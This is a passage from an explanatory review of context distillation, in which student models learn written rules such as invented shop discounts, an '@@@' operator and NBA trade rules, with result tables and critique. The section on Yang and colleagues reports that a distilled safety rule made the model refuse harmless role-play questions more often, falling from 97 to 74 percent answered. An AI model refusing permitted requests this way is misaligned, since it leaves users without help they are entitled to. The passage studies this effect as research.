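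The extractor made it possible to distil reasoning. The researchers trained a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out its working, which it did with 93 percent accuracy on the longest sums. A student trained on only the final answers improved from 0 to 95 percent accuracy without writing out any working. They repeated this with a larger model, mixing 10,000 addition examples with 65,536 examples of other tasks. Its accuracy on direct eight-digit addition rose only from 1 to 17 percent, but its accuracy on simple word problems, such as counting two people's turkeys, rose from 17 to 30 percent, an early case of transfer to a new dataset. Its score on other instructions hardly changed, from 57 to 58, but this is weak evidence of retention because most of the training data came from similar tasks.

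### Learning what the task is

For their experiments on written instructions, Snell and colleagues used Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks. Each task has a description and examples of good and bad answers, with explanations of what makes them good or bad. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on the training tasks and chose ten other tasks for the tests. The teacher was given a task's description with two good and two bad examples, while the student was given only the input. The teacher generated these inputs from a few examples. Training used 4,096 inputs once each, in batches of 16, for a total of 256 updates.

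The researchers scored the answers with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer:

| Model | Average Rouge-L |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 9.0 |
| Student after distillation | 34.7 |
| Teacher with the instructions | 43.4 |

The student closed about three quarters of the gap and needed 11.1 times fewer tokens per test than the teacher. Part of the gain in score was probably easy to achieve, because the student had no way of knowing what to do with the input before training. If a task calls for "yes" or "no", a student would score much better just by learning to answer with one of those two words, even if it hadn't learned how to choose between them.

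The next experiment removed this easy gain by giving both models the description and the examples. Only the teacher saw the explanations. For each of the ten tasks, the researchers measured how much the explanations improved the score when included in the prompt, and how much distilling them improved the student. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.75, so the student tended to gain more on tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher more. On some tasks the explanations did not help the teacher, so there was nothing useful to distil.

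The true correlation may be lower than 0.75. The ten tasks were the five on which explanations helped the teacher most and five on which they helped little, and leaving out the cases in between tends to raise a correlation. Both improvements are also measured from the same starting score. If chance made that score too low for some task, both improvements would look too large, which would create some correlation even if the two were unrelated.

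### Four tasks identified by number

The Berkeley group also used four classification tasks to test whether a student could store several instructions and apply the right one when given its number. In one task, Meta-Woz, the student reads four lines about a user and a chatbot and names the topic of their conversation. In an example from the dataset page *task1394 meta woz task classification*, a user asks a pizza restaurant's bot about a topping, and the correct answer is ORDER_PIZZA, one of 47 possible labels. The other tasks used sentence completions (COPA), questions about tweets (TweetQA) and titles of short stories (ROCStories).

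The teacher received a task's full instruction and an input, while the student received the same input with only a number, such as "[0]", in place of the instruction. After the student had trained on all four tasks together, the researchers reassigned the numbers and trained it again to test whether new associations could overwrite old ones.

They measured accuracy on inputs with the right number for their task, where a good student should score high, and on inputs with a wrong number, where it should score low. For example, suppose "[0]" means judging the sentiment of film reviews and "[1]" means deciding whether news articles are about sport. A student that receives a news article with "[0]" should try to judge its sentiment. If it reports whether the article is about sport, it is ignoring the number.

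The researchers also prepared the training data in two ways. With separate inputs, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. With mixed inputs, each number appeared with inputs from all four tasks. After the numbers had been reassigned, the accuracies in percent were as follows:

| Task | Separate inputs, right number | Separate inputs, wrong number | Mixed inputs, right number | Mixed inputs, wrong number |
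|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 77 | 85 | 76 | 18 |
| Meta-Woz | 34 | 29 | 47 | 0 |
| TweetQA | 61 | 31 | 63 | 0 |
| ROCStories | 98 | 97 | 94 | 44 |
| Average | 68 | 61 | 70 | 16 |

With the right numbers, the two students were almost equally accurate. But the student trained on separate inputs was nearly as accurate with a wrong number, because it usually performed whatever task suited the input. The student trained on mixed inputs mostly followed the number. A student that always followed the number might still score above zero with a wrong one, since two instructions can lead to the same answer by chance. This is least likely for Meta-Woz, which has distinctive labels, and the mixed-input student did score zero there.

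### Why the student ignored the number

When each task had its own inputs, film reviews always came with "[0]" and news articles with "[1]". A student could therefore match the teacher perfectly from the input alone, and using the number as well would not lower the loss. The model already tended to rely on the input before training, when it averaged 49 percent with the right numbers and 48 percent with wrong ones. It could often infer the task from the input, but it had not yet learned which task "[0]" referred to.

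Mixed inputs make this shortcut costly. The same news article now appears with all four numbers, and the teacher's answer depends on which instruction it has read. If p₁ to p₄ are the teacher's distributions under the four instructions, the best that a student can do without using the number is to predict their average:

q(v) = [p₁(v) + p₂(v) + p₃(v) + p₄(v)] / 4

If the teacher gives a different answer with certainty for each of the four instructions, this student gives each answer a probability of 0.25. Its forward KL at the token where the answers diverge is log 4, or about 1.39 nats, and it can only reduce this by using the number. Some combinations are odd, such as an instruction about story titles applied to a tweet, but the teacher's response is still useful for training if it differs from the responses to the other instructions.

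The separate inputs also undermined the test of overwriting, because a student that ignores the task numbers has nothing to overwrite when they are reassigned. Detailed results in Snell and colleagues show that the separate-input student largely ignored the numbers from the start. After the first round of training, it averaged 63 percent with the right numbers and 59 percent with the wrong ones. The mixed-input student averaged 69 and 15 percent after the first round, and 70 and 16 percent after the numbers were reassigned, so it had replaced the old associations with no visible loss of accuracy. This is encouraging for a shop that wants to update its rules, although switching four labels among familiar tasks is easier than learning rules with new content.

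### Choosing questions to train on

When a student sees only a customer's question, with no number, it has to recognise from the question which rule applies, and it may rely on the wrong part. Suppose every senior citizen in the shop's training data spends more than 50 dollars. The student can then match its teacher by giving every senior citizen 15 percent off, without learning that the discount has a minimum. New test questions written in the same way would not reveal the mistake. It would appear only with a smaller purchase, such as a 40-dollar lamp for which the student charged a senior citizen 34 dollars.

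The training questions should therefore include cases in which the misleading cue and the actual rule give different answers. For the seniors' discount, these would be older customers who spend too little and younger customers who spend enough. The training should also include questions to which none of the rules apply. If all the questions come from the shop, the student is not trained to leave prices unchanged in a school exercise. Adding some school exercises, with targets from a teacher that has not seen the discounts, would train it to do so. The test questions need the same variety, because the separate-input student's failure appeared only when it was given the wrong numbers.

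Varied questions do not help if the teacher itself applies a rule too widely. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues distilled prompts that each changed one fact and told the model to leave unrelated facts alone. One such prompt might move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. When asked about the changed fact in different words, the student favoured the new answer 79 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before training. But its accuracy on unrelated facts that shared the old answer fell from 80 to 48 percent. The teacher scored only 58 percent on these with the prompt in its context, so most of the drop was already in the targets. GPT-3, a larger model, scored 75 percent with the same prompts. A shop could check for this problem before training by giving the teacher all thirty discounts and the school exercise about the 60-dollar coat, and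 seeing whether it answers 60.

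## Learning from a written rule compared with learning from examples

A shop could teach its assistant the seniors' discount without writing the rule down. It could fine-tune a model on old bills with the correct totals and hope that the model works out the 50-dollar minimum for itself. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, compared this kind of training with distillation from a written rule, using between 4 and 64 examples. They tested three rules, one at a time:

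- An invented operator, "@@@", adds two numbers and then adds 1, so 12 @@@ 13 is 26.
- Users sometimes tell a model to play a character who ignores the law, and then ask that character for something harmful. The model must refuse, but it must still answer harmless questions in the same role play, such as how to make a cheesecake.
- The model must criticise the environmental policies of an imaginary President Bob and be positive about everything else he does in politics.

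The main experiments used a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model from Meta that already followed simple instructions. To make the training data, the researchers put the rule in this model's prompt, let it answer the training questions and corrected its mistakes by hand. The example-based student then trained on the questions and corrected answers, with the answers as hard labels. The distilled student used the same questions and answers, but its targets came from a teacher:

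1. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on the corrected answers, with the rule in its prompt. This copy becomes the teacher.
2. The teacher reads the rule, a question and its answer. At each token of the answer it supplies its next-token probabilities and its hidden states, which are the results of its internal layers.
3. The student reads the question and answer without the rule.
4. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter so that the student's probabilities and hidden states move closer to the teacher's.

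The rule never appears in either student's input, but it helped produce the training answers for both. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of training target for the same answers more than it compares learning from a rule with learning from examples.

The first step compensated for a weak model. Given only the written "@@@" rule, the model tended to answer with the plain sum, so the researchers added three worked examples to the prompt. With the examples but no rule, it scored 2 percent. *Enabling Large Language Models to Learn from Rules* (2023), the first version of the paper, notes that when the model answered wrongly, the right answer was among its most probable candidates. Fine-tuning the teacher may therefore have needed only to move that answer to the top.

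### What the hidden states add

A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token and passes on to the next layer. The 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 5,120 numbers. Yang and colleagues add a term for these states to the forward KL:

L = L_KL + α L_hidden

L_hidden = average of MSE(h_teacher / ‖h_teacher‖, h_student / ‖h_student‖), over all layers and answer tokens

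MSE is the mean squared error. Dividing each state by its length leaves only its direction, so the error between two states at an angle θ is (2 − 2 cos θ)/5,120. This is only 0.0004 even when the states are perpendicular, so the researchers set α to 10,000. Perpendicular states then add about 3.9 to the loss, and states 10 degrees apart add about 0.06.

The extra term could help because the output contains little information about how the teacher reached its answer. LLaMA models write numbers one digit at a time. The answer to 12 @@@ 13 is 26 with the rule and 25 without it, so only the second digit depends on the rule. Matching the teacher's hidden states adds a target at every layer. Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) used a similar pair of losses to distil documents in *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*. They argue that the hidden-state term gives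 each LoRA layer a more direct signal about what to change.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues removed the term and tested the students on 100 new "@@@" sums with numbers of up to two digits. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Model size | Training targets | 4 examples | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Probabilities and hidden states | 63.8 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 79.6 |
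| 7 billion | Probabilities only | 3.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| 13 billion | Probabilities and hidden states | 12.2 | 55.8 | 84.8 | 97.4 |
| 13 billion | Probabilities only | 0.2 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 28.2 |
| 33 billion | Probabilities and hidden states | 15.6 | 70.2 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| 33 billion | Probabilities only | 0.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.8 |

The researchers' conclusion that a student cannot learn the new task without the hidden states seems too strong. Training made 20 passes over the examples in batches of four, so a student with four examples had only 20 updates, and one with 32 examples had 160. The paper gives a single learning rate for the arithmetic task, which may have suited the full method better than the version without hidden states. Results also varied widely between runs. For the smallest model with 32 examples, the standard deviation was 26.8 points, about what five runs would give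 if one scored near 70 percent and the other four near 5 percent. The student may therefore have occasionally learned the rule from soft labels alone, and longer training might have made this reliable. The example-based student did reasonably well with 32 examples, so the answers contained enough information.

Snell and colleagues also distilled instructions successfully without hidden states, though they used 4,096 inputs per task. Their method used approximate soft labels, so it is closer to the student trained only on probabilities, although Yang and colleagues treat it as equivalent to their example-based training.

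Other experiments have found smaller benefits. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, put worked examples in the teacher's prompt instead of a rule, and matched the outputs of its attention layers. They tested one-billion-parameter Llama models on school mathematics and on judging the sentiment of film reviews:

| Training targets | Mathematics, 4 examples | Film reviews, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
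| Hard labels | 28.2% | 52.3% |
| Soft labels | 36.1% | 55.9% |
| Hard labels and attention outputs | 37.0% | 66.9% |

Soft labels gave nearly all the improvement in mathematics. Matching the attention outputs seems to have helped more with the film reviews, but the standard deviation there was 18 points.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary distillation, where both models see the same input. Adding hidden states to the KL loss improved the scores of shortened copies of a model trained on a commonsense test by 2 to 3 percent. *Token Distillation* (2025) found no significant difference between matching hidden states and matching logits when teaching a model new vocabulary. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a student on hidden states alone, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 83,248, compared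 with about 18 for students trained on probabilities. Hidden states therefore look most useful as an addition to probabilities when there are very few examples.

### How many examples each method needs

On the "@@@" task, the distilled 13-billion-parameter student reached 84.8 percent with 16 examples, while the example-based student needed about 32 to do well. Yang and colleagues found that the distilled student also did better on 100 sums with three- or four-digit numbers, which neither student had seen in training.

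The other two tasks had 200 test questions each. Half called for the unusual behaviour (a refusal or criticism of Bob) and half for the normal one. The scores below are averages of the two halves, so a model that always refuses, or never does, gets 50:

| Training examples | Role play, example-based | Role play, distilled | Bob, example-based | Bob, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64.9 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 63.2 |
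| 16 | 75.4 | 83.4 | 62.8 | 68.3 |
| 32 | 77.6 | 81.6 | 72.7 | 79.2 |
| 64 | 76.0 | 82.4 | 70.3 | 78.2 |

For role play, the distilled student did better with 16 examples than the example-based student did with 64. For the rule about Bob, both students scored best with 32 examples, but the distilled student's best score was higher. The researchers chose the best version of each student using as many extra examples as it was trained on, so a student trained on 16 examples needed 32 in total. Increasing the training set from 64 to 128 examples made both methods worse.

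The distilled student beat the in-context baseline for role play (71.0) with 8 examples and the one for Bob (67.5) with 16, probably because the fine-tuned teacher was better than the original model. With the rule in its prompt, the teacher scored between 81 and 95 on these tasks, 4 to 21 points above its student.

The teacher also needed the rule in its prompt. Without the rule, the teacher trained on 64 examples criticised Bob's environmental policies in only 0.6 percent of its answers. It had learned to use the rule when prompted with it, but had not stored the rule in its weights.

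Yang and colleagues conclude that distillation generalises better than training on examples. Their results support this for new inputs. The test sums had more digits than the training sums, and the role-play tests combined new questions with ten role-play prompts that the student had not seen. But each student learned a single rule, so the experiments do not show whether learning one rule makes a student better at learning another, or whether a student can combine several, as a shop's assistant must. They also provide little evidence that students kept their earlier abilities. All the arithmetic tests used "@@@", so a student that had started to apply the new rule to ordinary addition, answering 26 to 12 + 13, could still have got a perfect score.

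All of these models are old. LLaMA 2 dates from July 2023, and the 33-billion-parameter model was based on the original LLaMA from that February. Even with the safety rule in its prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model refused only 47 percent of the harmful questions. A current model would probably follow all three rules from the prompt, making the fine-tuned teacher unnecessary. The arithmetic results already suggest this. With the untrained model as teacher, distillation worked badly at 7 billion parameters, but at 33 billion it beat example-based training in three of four settings.

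### Learning where a rule stops

The rule about Bob is a harder test than "@@@" because the student must also learn when not to apply it. Every question mentions Bob, so a student could learn to criticise him whatever the topic. The average scores partly hide this mistake, but the share of critical answers on each type of question reveals it:

| Model | Critical on the environment (should be 100%) | Critical on other policies (should be 0%) |
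|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Teacher, 64 examples, with the rule | 89 | 9 |
| Example-based student, 8 examples | 44 | 36 |
| Distilled student, 8 examples | 65 | 39 |
| Example-based student, 64 examples | 85 | 45 |
| Distilled student, 64 examples | 84 | 27 |

With eight examples, the example-based student barely distinguished between the two types of question. With 64 examples, both students criticised the environmental policies almost as often as the teacher did, but they also criticised Bob far too often on other subjects. Distillation reduced this excess criticism but did not eliminate it.

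This rule spread to Bob's other policies mainly during training, whereas in the experiment by Snell and colleagues the teacher already made most of the mistakes with the changed facts. Here the teacher criticised Bob's other policies in 9 percent of its answers and the distilled student did so in 27 percent, so a better teacher might not be enough to stop the rule from spreading.

The first version of the paper used a simpler rule that called for negative answers about one real politician and normal answers to everything else. The politician's name was enough to tell the two cases apart. In that version, Yang and colleagues reported that students trained on 16 examples applied this rule and the "@@@" rule correctly in more than 80 percent of tests. The later version reports 68 percent for the rule with an exception, using the same number of examples. However, all the later questions were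 about Bob, so they did not test whether the student had also begun to criticise other presidents' environmental policies.

The safety rule also overgeneralised. The model answered 97 percent of the harmless questions in role play before training, but only 74 percent after distillation with 64 examples. Here the teacher also answered 74 percent, so the student may simply have copied its tendency to refuse. The researchers had already cut the learning rate to a third of the value for the other tasks to prevent excessive refusals.

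Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, tested this problem with 100 rules that each apply only in certain situations. One rule told the model to answer specific Python programming questions with code and no explanation. The tests included unrelated questions, such as when the Haitian revolution began, and near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, also from 2023. The first score below measures how much more closely the answers followed the rule where it applied, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much they changed where it did not apply:

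| Method | Where the rule applies (higher is better) | Where it does not (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Context distillation with hard labels | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, with counter-examples | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The rule spread most to questions where it didn't apply when it was in the prompt, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply it only where relevant. A teacher prompted this way would pass on many unwanted changes to the student. Adding counter-examples, which paired near misses and unrelated questions with the original model's answers, halved the spread of the distilled rule but also made the student follow it less where it should.

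C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues propose, had a better balance. It also trains on counter-examples, but where the rule applies, it trains the model to prefer an answer that follows the rule over its original answer. The counter-examples worked better with hard labels than with soft ones. When the researchers trained the student to match the original model's full distributions on them, it followed the rule much less where the rule applied. They suggest that small changes to the model's probabilities on unrelated questions may help. A shop that adds school exercises to its training data might therefore do better to use the original model's answers as hard labels, although this result comes from C3PO and may not hold for ordinary soft-label distillation.

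## Thirty discount rules and the NBA trade rules

Yang and colleagues taught each student a single rule, but a shop's assistant has to know dozens and work out which ones apply to a particular bill. In April 2026, Asawa and colleagues tested this case with SIEVE, a method that starts from the written rules and only three example questions. They applied it to the thirty discounts of their imaginary shop, the NBA's trade rules and a grammar book.

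### What a single bill requires

The seniors' discount rarely applies on its own. By itself, it would reduce the price of two 40-dollar lamps to 68 dollars. But the full rule set also takes 10 percent off home goods for anyone who spends at least 60 dollars on them, so a senior should pay 61.20 dollars.

Each test question describes a customer and a shopping cart, and asks for the final price. In an example from Asawa and colleagues, a senior citizen who has been a member for four years buys two pairs of shoes at 85 dollars, a jacket at 60 and a coffee maker at 45. The total is 275 dollars, and there is no promotional code. The question also gives the order in which to apply the discounts:

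1. In each category of goods, take off only the highest percentage discount for that category.
2. From what remains, take off only the highest percentage discount on the whole purchase.
3. Subtract any fixed amounts.

Six of the thirty rules apply to this cart, but only two of them change the price:

| Rule | Discount | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75 dollars of clothing | 10% off clothing | −23.00 |
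| Senior citizen spending at least 50 dollars | 15% off the total | −37.80 |
| Total of at least 200 dollars | 10% off the total | none |
| Total of at least 150 dollars | 5% off the total | none |
| Member for at least three years | 10% off the total | none |
| Member for at least one year | 5% off the total | none |

The clothing falls from 230 dollars to 207. Adding the coffee maker gives 252, and taking off 15 percent leaves 214.20. A model that omits the clothing discount will charge 233.75. One that takes off the seniors' 15 percent and then both 10 percent discounts will charge 173.50. A model could also wrongly apply the home-goods discount to the coffee maker, which costs too little to qualify.

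The example is slightly flawed because it labels the shoes and the jacket "apparel" while the rule says "clothing", so a very literal reader would also get 233.75.

The test questions state the order in which to apply the discounts, so the student has to remember the thirty discounts and their conditions but not the policy for combining them. Distilling that policy as well would be a harder task.

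### From rules to training questions

Three example questions are far too few to train on, so SIEVE generates thousands more from the rules themselves:

1. A language model splits the rules into units that should each make sense alone. In the shop, every discount is one unit.
2. A base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, picks three to five units that could apply together.
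3. A model writes a realistic question to which those units apply, using the three examples as a guide.
4. A model checks which units really do apply to the finished question.
5. The teacher reads the question with only the applicable units and writes an answer.
6. The student trains on the question and answer without any rules, matching the teacher's 100 most probable tokens at each position.

The check in step 4 is necessary because a question can trigger rules other than the ones it was written to illustrate. For example, a cart written to illustrate the seniors' and clothing discounts may cost more than 200 dollars, which triggers another rule.

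Splitting works well for the shop because each discount states its own condition. Legal text is harder to split because one clause can depend on another. For example, one of the basketball units that Asawa and colleagues print allows annual salary increases "in accordance with Section 5(a)(1) above". Without that section, the teacher lacks the information to determine how large an increase may be.

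Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, measured how much such details matter. They also split documents into rules and select the applicable ones, but they put the selected rules in the prompt instead of distilling them. One step rewrites vague conditions, such as "when the contract is sufficiently large", into ones a model can check. Without this step, the average number of rules selected for a basketball problem rose from 14 to 34, and accuracy fell from 35.9 to 29.2 percent, slightly below the score with no rules.

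The wording of the check also mattered. In another of their tasks, a model rewrote biased sentences from Wikipedia. It fixed 68.2 percent of them when the check was whether the sentence met each rule's condition, but 63.6 percent when the check was only whether the rule was relevant, about the same as with every rule in the prompt. In SIEVE, errors of this kind would go into the training data, where the teacher would give the wrong price with high confidence.

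Step 3 could also leave some conditions without near misses, such as a senior citizen buying a 40-dollar lamp, because it requires questions to which the chosen rules apply. Many carts will contain near misses by accident, as the coffee maker shows, but the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

### Accuracy on new carts

A program generated the test carts and computed the correct prices. Asawa and colleagues compared SIEVE with ordinary context distillation, in which the teacher sees all thirty rules. The main experiments used a Qwen3 model from Alibaba:

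| Training questions | Rules shown to the teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 examples | All 30 | 3% |
| 8,000 synthetic | All 30 | 30% |
| 8,000 synthetic | Only the applicable ones | 36% |
| 4,096 from the test program | All 30 | 27.11% |
| 4,096 synthetic | Only the applicable ones | 33.98% |

Most of the improvement came from more questions, which raised accuracy by 27 points. Hiding the rules that did not apply added another six points.

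In the last two rows, the ordinary method should have had an advantage because its training questions came from the same program as the test, but it still scored almost seven points lower. Asawa and colleagues conclude that selecting the rules may matter more than the quality of the questions. That is plausible, but the two students were trained on different questions as well as having teachers with different rules. Carts from the program may trigger more rules than carts written around three to five rules, and the teacher would then make more mistakes. The comparison at 8,000 questions is cleaner because both students used synthetic questions.

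The differences look too large to come from chance variation in grading. The shop accuracies reported to two decimals are all multiples of 1/1,280, which suggests that each score is based on 1,280 graded answers. A score near 36 percent would then have a standard error of about 1.3 points, or more if several answers were to the same cart. Training the same student twice could also give somewhat different scores.

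The researchers also asked whether it is better to write more questions or to have the teacher answer each question several times:

| Questions | Answers per question | Total answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 30.23% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 | 33.98% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 8,192 | 37.97% |
| 8,192 | 1 | 8,192 | 35.78% |

These results suggest that new questions matter most at first, and that repeated answers help once the questions are varied enough. The evidence that repeated answers help is thin, since a gap of 2.2 points could easily be chance. Still, 1,024 questions with eight answers each did about as well as 8,192 questions. Repeated answers may help because they show the student several ways of working through the same bill.

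These results are evidence of generalisation to new inputs, because the student priced carts it had not seen, under the thirty rules it had trained on. Many of those carts must have combined the rules in new ways, but the overall score does not separate new combinations from familiar ones. Even the best student mispriced more than three in five carts, so it is too inaccurate for a shop to use.

All thirty rules were also learned together. *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* describes a simpler method of the same type, which samples an answer with an instruction in the prompt and then fine-tunes the model on that answer without the instruction. In preliminary tests of that method, models got worse at rules they had learned earlier as feedback accumulated. Adding a thirty-first discount rule could have the same effect on the first thirty, so they are worth retesting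 afterwards.

### How a student can beat its in-context baseline

Asawa and colleagues report that SIEVE improved on the in-context baseline by 37.7 percent, apparently in the shop. This must be a relative gain, because a gain of 37.7 percentage points would put the baseline at almost zero. The baseline was therefore probably between 26 and 28 percent.

The student can do better than a model with the same original weights that can read the rules, because the student learned from a teacher's answers to an easier task. SIEVE's teacher received only the discounts that applied, whereas the baseline has to find them among all thirty.

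As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model identifies each relevant discount 80 percent of the time in the full list and 95 percent in a list of six. It will identify both discounts that determine the example cart's price 64 percent of the time with the full list and about 90 percent with the short one. If the student learns to recall discounts as reliably as the teacher identified them in the short list, it will beat the baseline.

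Long lists of rules do cause such errors. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested models on airline baggage fees, income tax and basketball trades, and found that irrelevant rules made them significantly less accurate. The rules that models overlooked most often were mainly those that apply only under particular conditions, as every discount in the shop does. Models also combined rules wrongly. For a bag that was both too heavy and too large, one model added a 30-dollar fee to a 200-dollar fee, although the airline charges only the higher fee. Applying every discount to the 275-dollar cart would be the same kind of mistake.

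The experiments by Sun and colleagues help to separate the effect of selecting rules from the effect of training. The table gives the percentage of biased sentences that a model fixed and of basketball problems that it solved:

| Task | Model | No rules | All rules | Applicable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | DeepSeek-V4 | 32.7 | 63.5 | 68.2 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Qwen3-30B | 6.5 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
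| Basketball trades | DeepSeek-V4 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 44.2 |
| Basketball trades | Qwen3-30B | 30.1 | 34.0 | 35.9 |

Selecting the applicable rules helped in every row, by two to five points. The samples were small, with 107 sentences and 156 basketball problems, so the largest gain in basketball amounts to seven problems. But the gains are consistent in direction and similar in size to the six-point gain in the shop.

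Even if selecting rules in the prompt works about as well as distillation, it requires more computation for each question. The method of Sun and colleagues makes a separate yes-or-no judgment about each rule for every question, or 195 judgments per basketball problem. SIEVE checks the rules before training, so the finished student doesn't have to check them when it answers.

Selection is probably only part of the explanation. The student whose teacher saw all thirty rules scored 30 percent, which also seems to be above the baseline. It had trained on 8,000 carts, while the baseline model had no such training. If the teacher applied the clothing discount in most answers but overlooked it in some, a student trained on hundreds of carts with clothing could still learn the discount, and would no longer have to find it in a long prompt.

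Less context for the teacher can also help in mathematics. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher either a full worked solution or a hint of about 18 to 39 tokens. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 1.4 and 1.6 points higher with the best type of hint than with the full solution, but a student with 1.7 billion did best with the full solution. These results are only loosely comparable to removing rules, because the hints left out useful steps, whereas SIEVE removes only rules that do not apply.

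### Basketball trades

The shop's rules are short and invented. For a longer and more realistic set, Asawa and colleagues used the basketball part of RuleArena. Its 54 rules average about 400 tokens each and come mostly from the 2023 agreement between the National Basketball Association (NBA) and its players. Annotators who knew the rules wrote 216 problems. A typical problem describes several teams' payrolls and players' contracts, then lists proposed deals. The model must say whether the deals are allowed and, if not, which team and which deal break the rules.

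SIEVE did 10 percent better than distillation with the same questions and all the rules, and 37.5 percent better than distillation with three examples. These percentages are probably relative, like the one for the shop, so a rise from 30 to 33 percent would count as 10 percent better. With 16,000 training examples, SIEVE matched the in-context baseline.

Such a difference could come from one or two problems. Asawa and colleagues tested on Level 2, which they call the most difficult. Zhou and colleagues number the levels from 1 to 3, but Sun and colleagues count from 0, so Level 2 is probably the top level. That level has only 46 problems, so each is worth 2.2 points.

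Basketball is also a poor test of whether a student has absorbed the rules. As the table above shows, DeepSeek-V4 solved 42.9 percent of the problems without any rules in its prompt, and slightly fewer with all the rules there. A model's pretraining data may have covered the league's rules. A model can also guess, because "allowed" is a complete answer whenever the deals are legal. A distilled student's score therefore means little without the same model's score before training, also measured without the rules. The shop is more informative because no model could have learned its discounts in advance.

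Choosing the right rules did not help with the hardest problems either. On problems with three or more transactions, DeepSeek-V4 scored 15.4 percent (4 of 26) whether it was given no rules, all the rules or only the applicable ones. The difficulty seems to have been combining the rules, and a student model can learn little about that from a teacher that cannot do it.

### A grammar book

In the last test, a model translates between English and Kalamang, a language with hardly any text on the internet. The benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), supplies a grammar book instead. Asawa and colleagues used a version with about 50,000 tokens, along with about 375 pairs of translated sentences.

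The model's context window held only 32,000 tokens, so an ordinary teacher could not have read the whole book. SIEVE avoids this problem because its teacher needs only the word lists, grammar rules and sample sentences that bear on one question. The researchers compared it with Cartridges, a method that stores a long document in a trained key-value cache instead of the model's weights. They scored the translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference:

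| Method | chrF |
|---|---|
| No grammar book | 15.88 |
| Cartridges, 16,000 examples | 19.10 |
| SIEVE, 16,000 examples | 24.48 |

Asawa and colleagues contradict themselves about how this compares with a model that has the book in its prompt. They write in one passage that SIEVE can match in-context performance on both basketball and translation with 16,000 examples, and in another that SIEVE and Cartridges both fall short of it on translation because such a long text is hard to memorise. The second statement seems safer to rely on because it is specific to translation and gives a reason. The in-context baseline was at a disadvantage, since the researchers had to extend the model's context window to fit the book.

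Translation also depends heavily on vocabulary. A student could gain several points by learning what common words mean, without learning any grammar, so this result is weaker evidence of rule-following than the shop result.

### When the teacher cannot follow the rules

Asawa and colleagues repeated the shop experiment with two other models of 8 billion parameters, using 8,000 training examples:

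| Model | Rules in the prompt | After distillation, no rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rnj 1 | 13.98% | 17.03% |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.53% | 3.44% |

Essential AI's Rnj 1, like Qwen3, improved on its in-context baseline. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, rarely priced a cart correctly even with the rules in its context. After distillation, its accuracy was 3.44 percent, down from 4.53. The drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the model learned the rules.

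The researchers conclude that the method needs a model that is reasonably good at the task. They used Llama for several steps in the pipeline, including writing the questions and answering them, so it is impossible to tell from the final score which step went wrong. The researchers suggest that a different model could generate the data. A stronger model might write better questions and, if it also served as the teacher, give better answers. Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned their weak teacher on corrected answers first.

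Other methods rest on the same assumption. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher a worked example of the answer to each question. Before using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a teacher, they tested how well it could choose and call software tools. It succeeded on 42 percent of requests without the example and on all of them with it. They also read 50 of its explanations and found the reasoning valid in every one. This test is easier than the shop sets because the example already contains a correct answer, whereas the teacher still has to apply a discount rule to the cart. A shop could still run a similar check with little effort before training, by giving the teacher a few dozen carts with the applicable rules and checking its prices.

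The student's starting ability also affects whether the teacher or the student should write the training answers. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models try each of a set of mathematics problems 128 times and grouped the problems by success rate. On problems the student never solved, training on answers written by the teacher, as SIEVE does, improved the student substantially, while training on its own answers barely helped. On problems the student already solved more than 60 percent of the time, its own answers worked better.

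A second experiment suggests why. Hao and colleagues taught a student model invented facts with answers 4 to 32 tokens long. The student learned answers of all lengths quickly when trained on teacher-written answers, but when trained on its own, it learned the short ones first and the long ones much later. This is because the teacher's corrections to the end of an answer help little until the student starts to write the beginning.

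Similarly, a student that has never seen the shop's discounts is unlikely to write that senior citizens get 15 percent off, and even less likely to continue with the clothing discount. Teacher-written answers therefore seem better for introducing arbitrary rules, although the student's own answers may work better once it gets most carts right.

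## System prompts and game rules learned from the student's own answers

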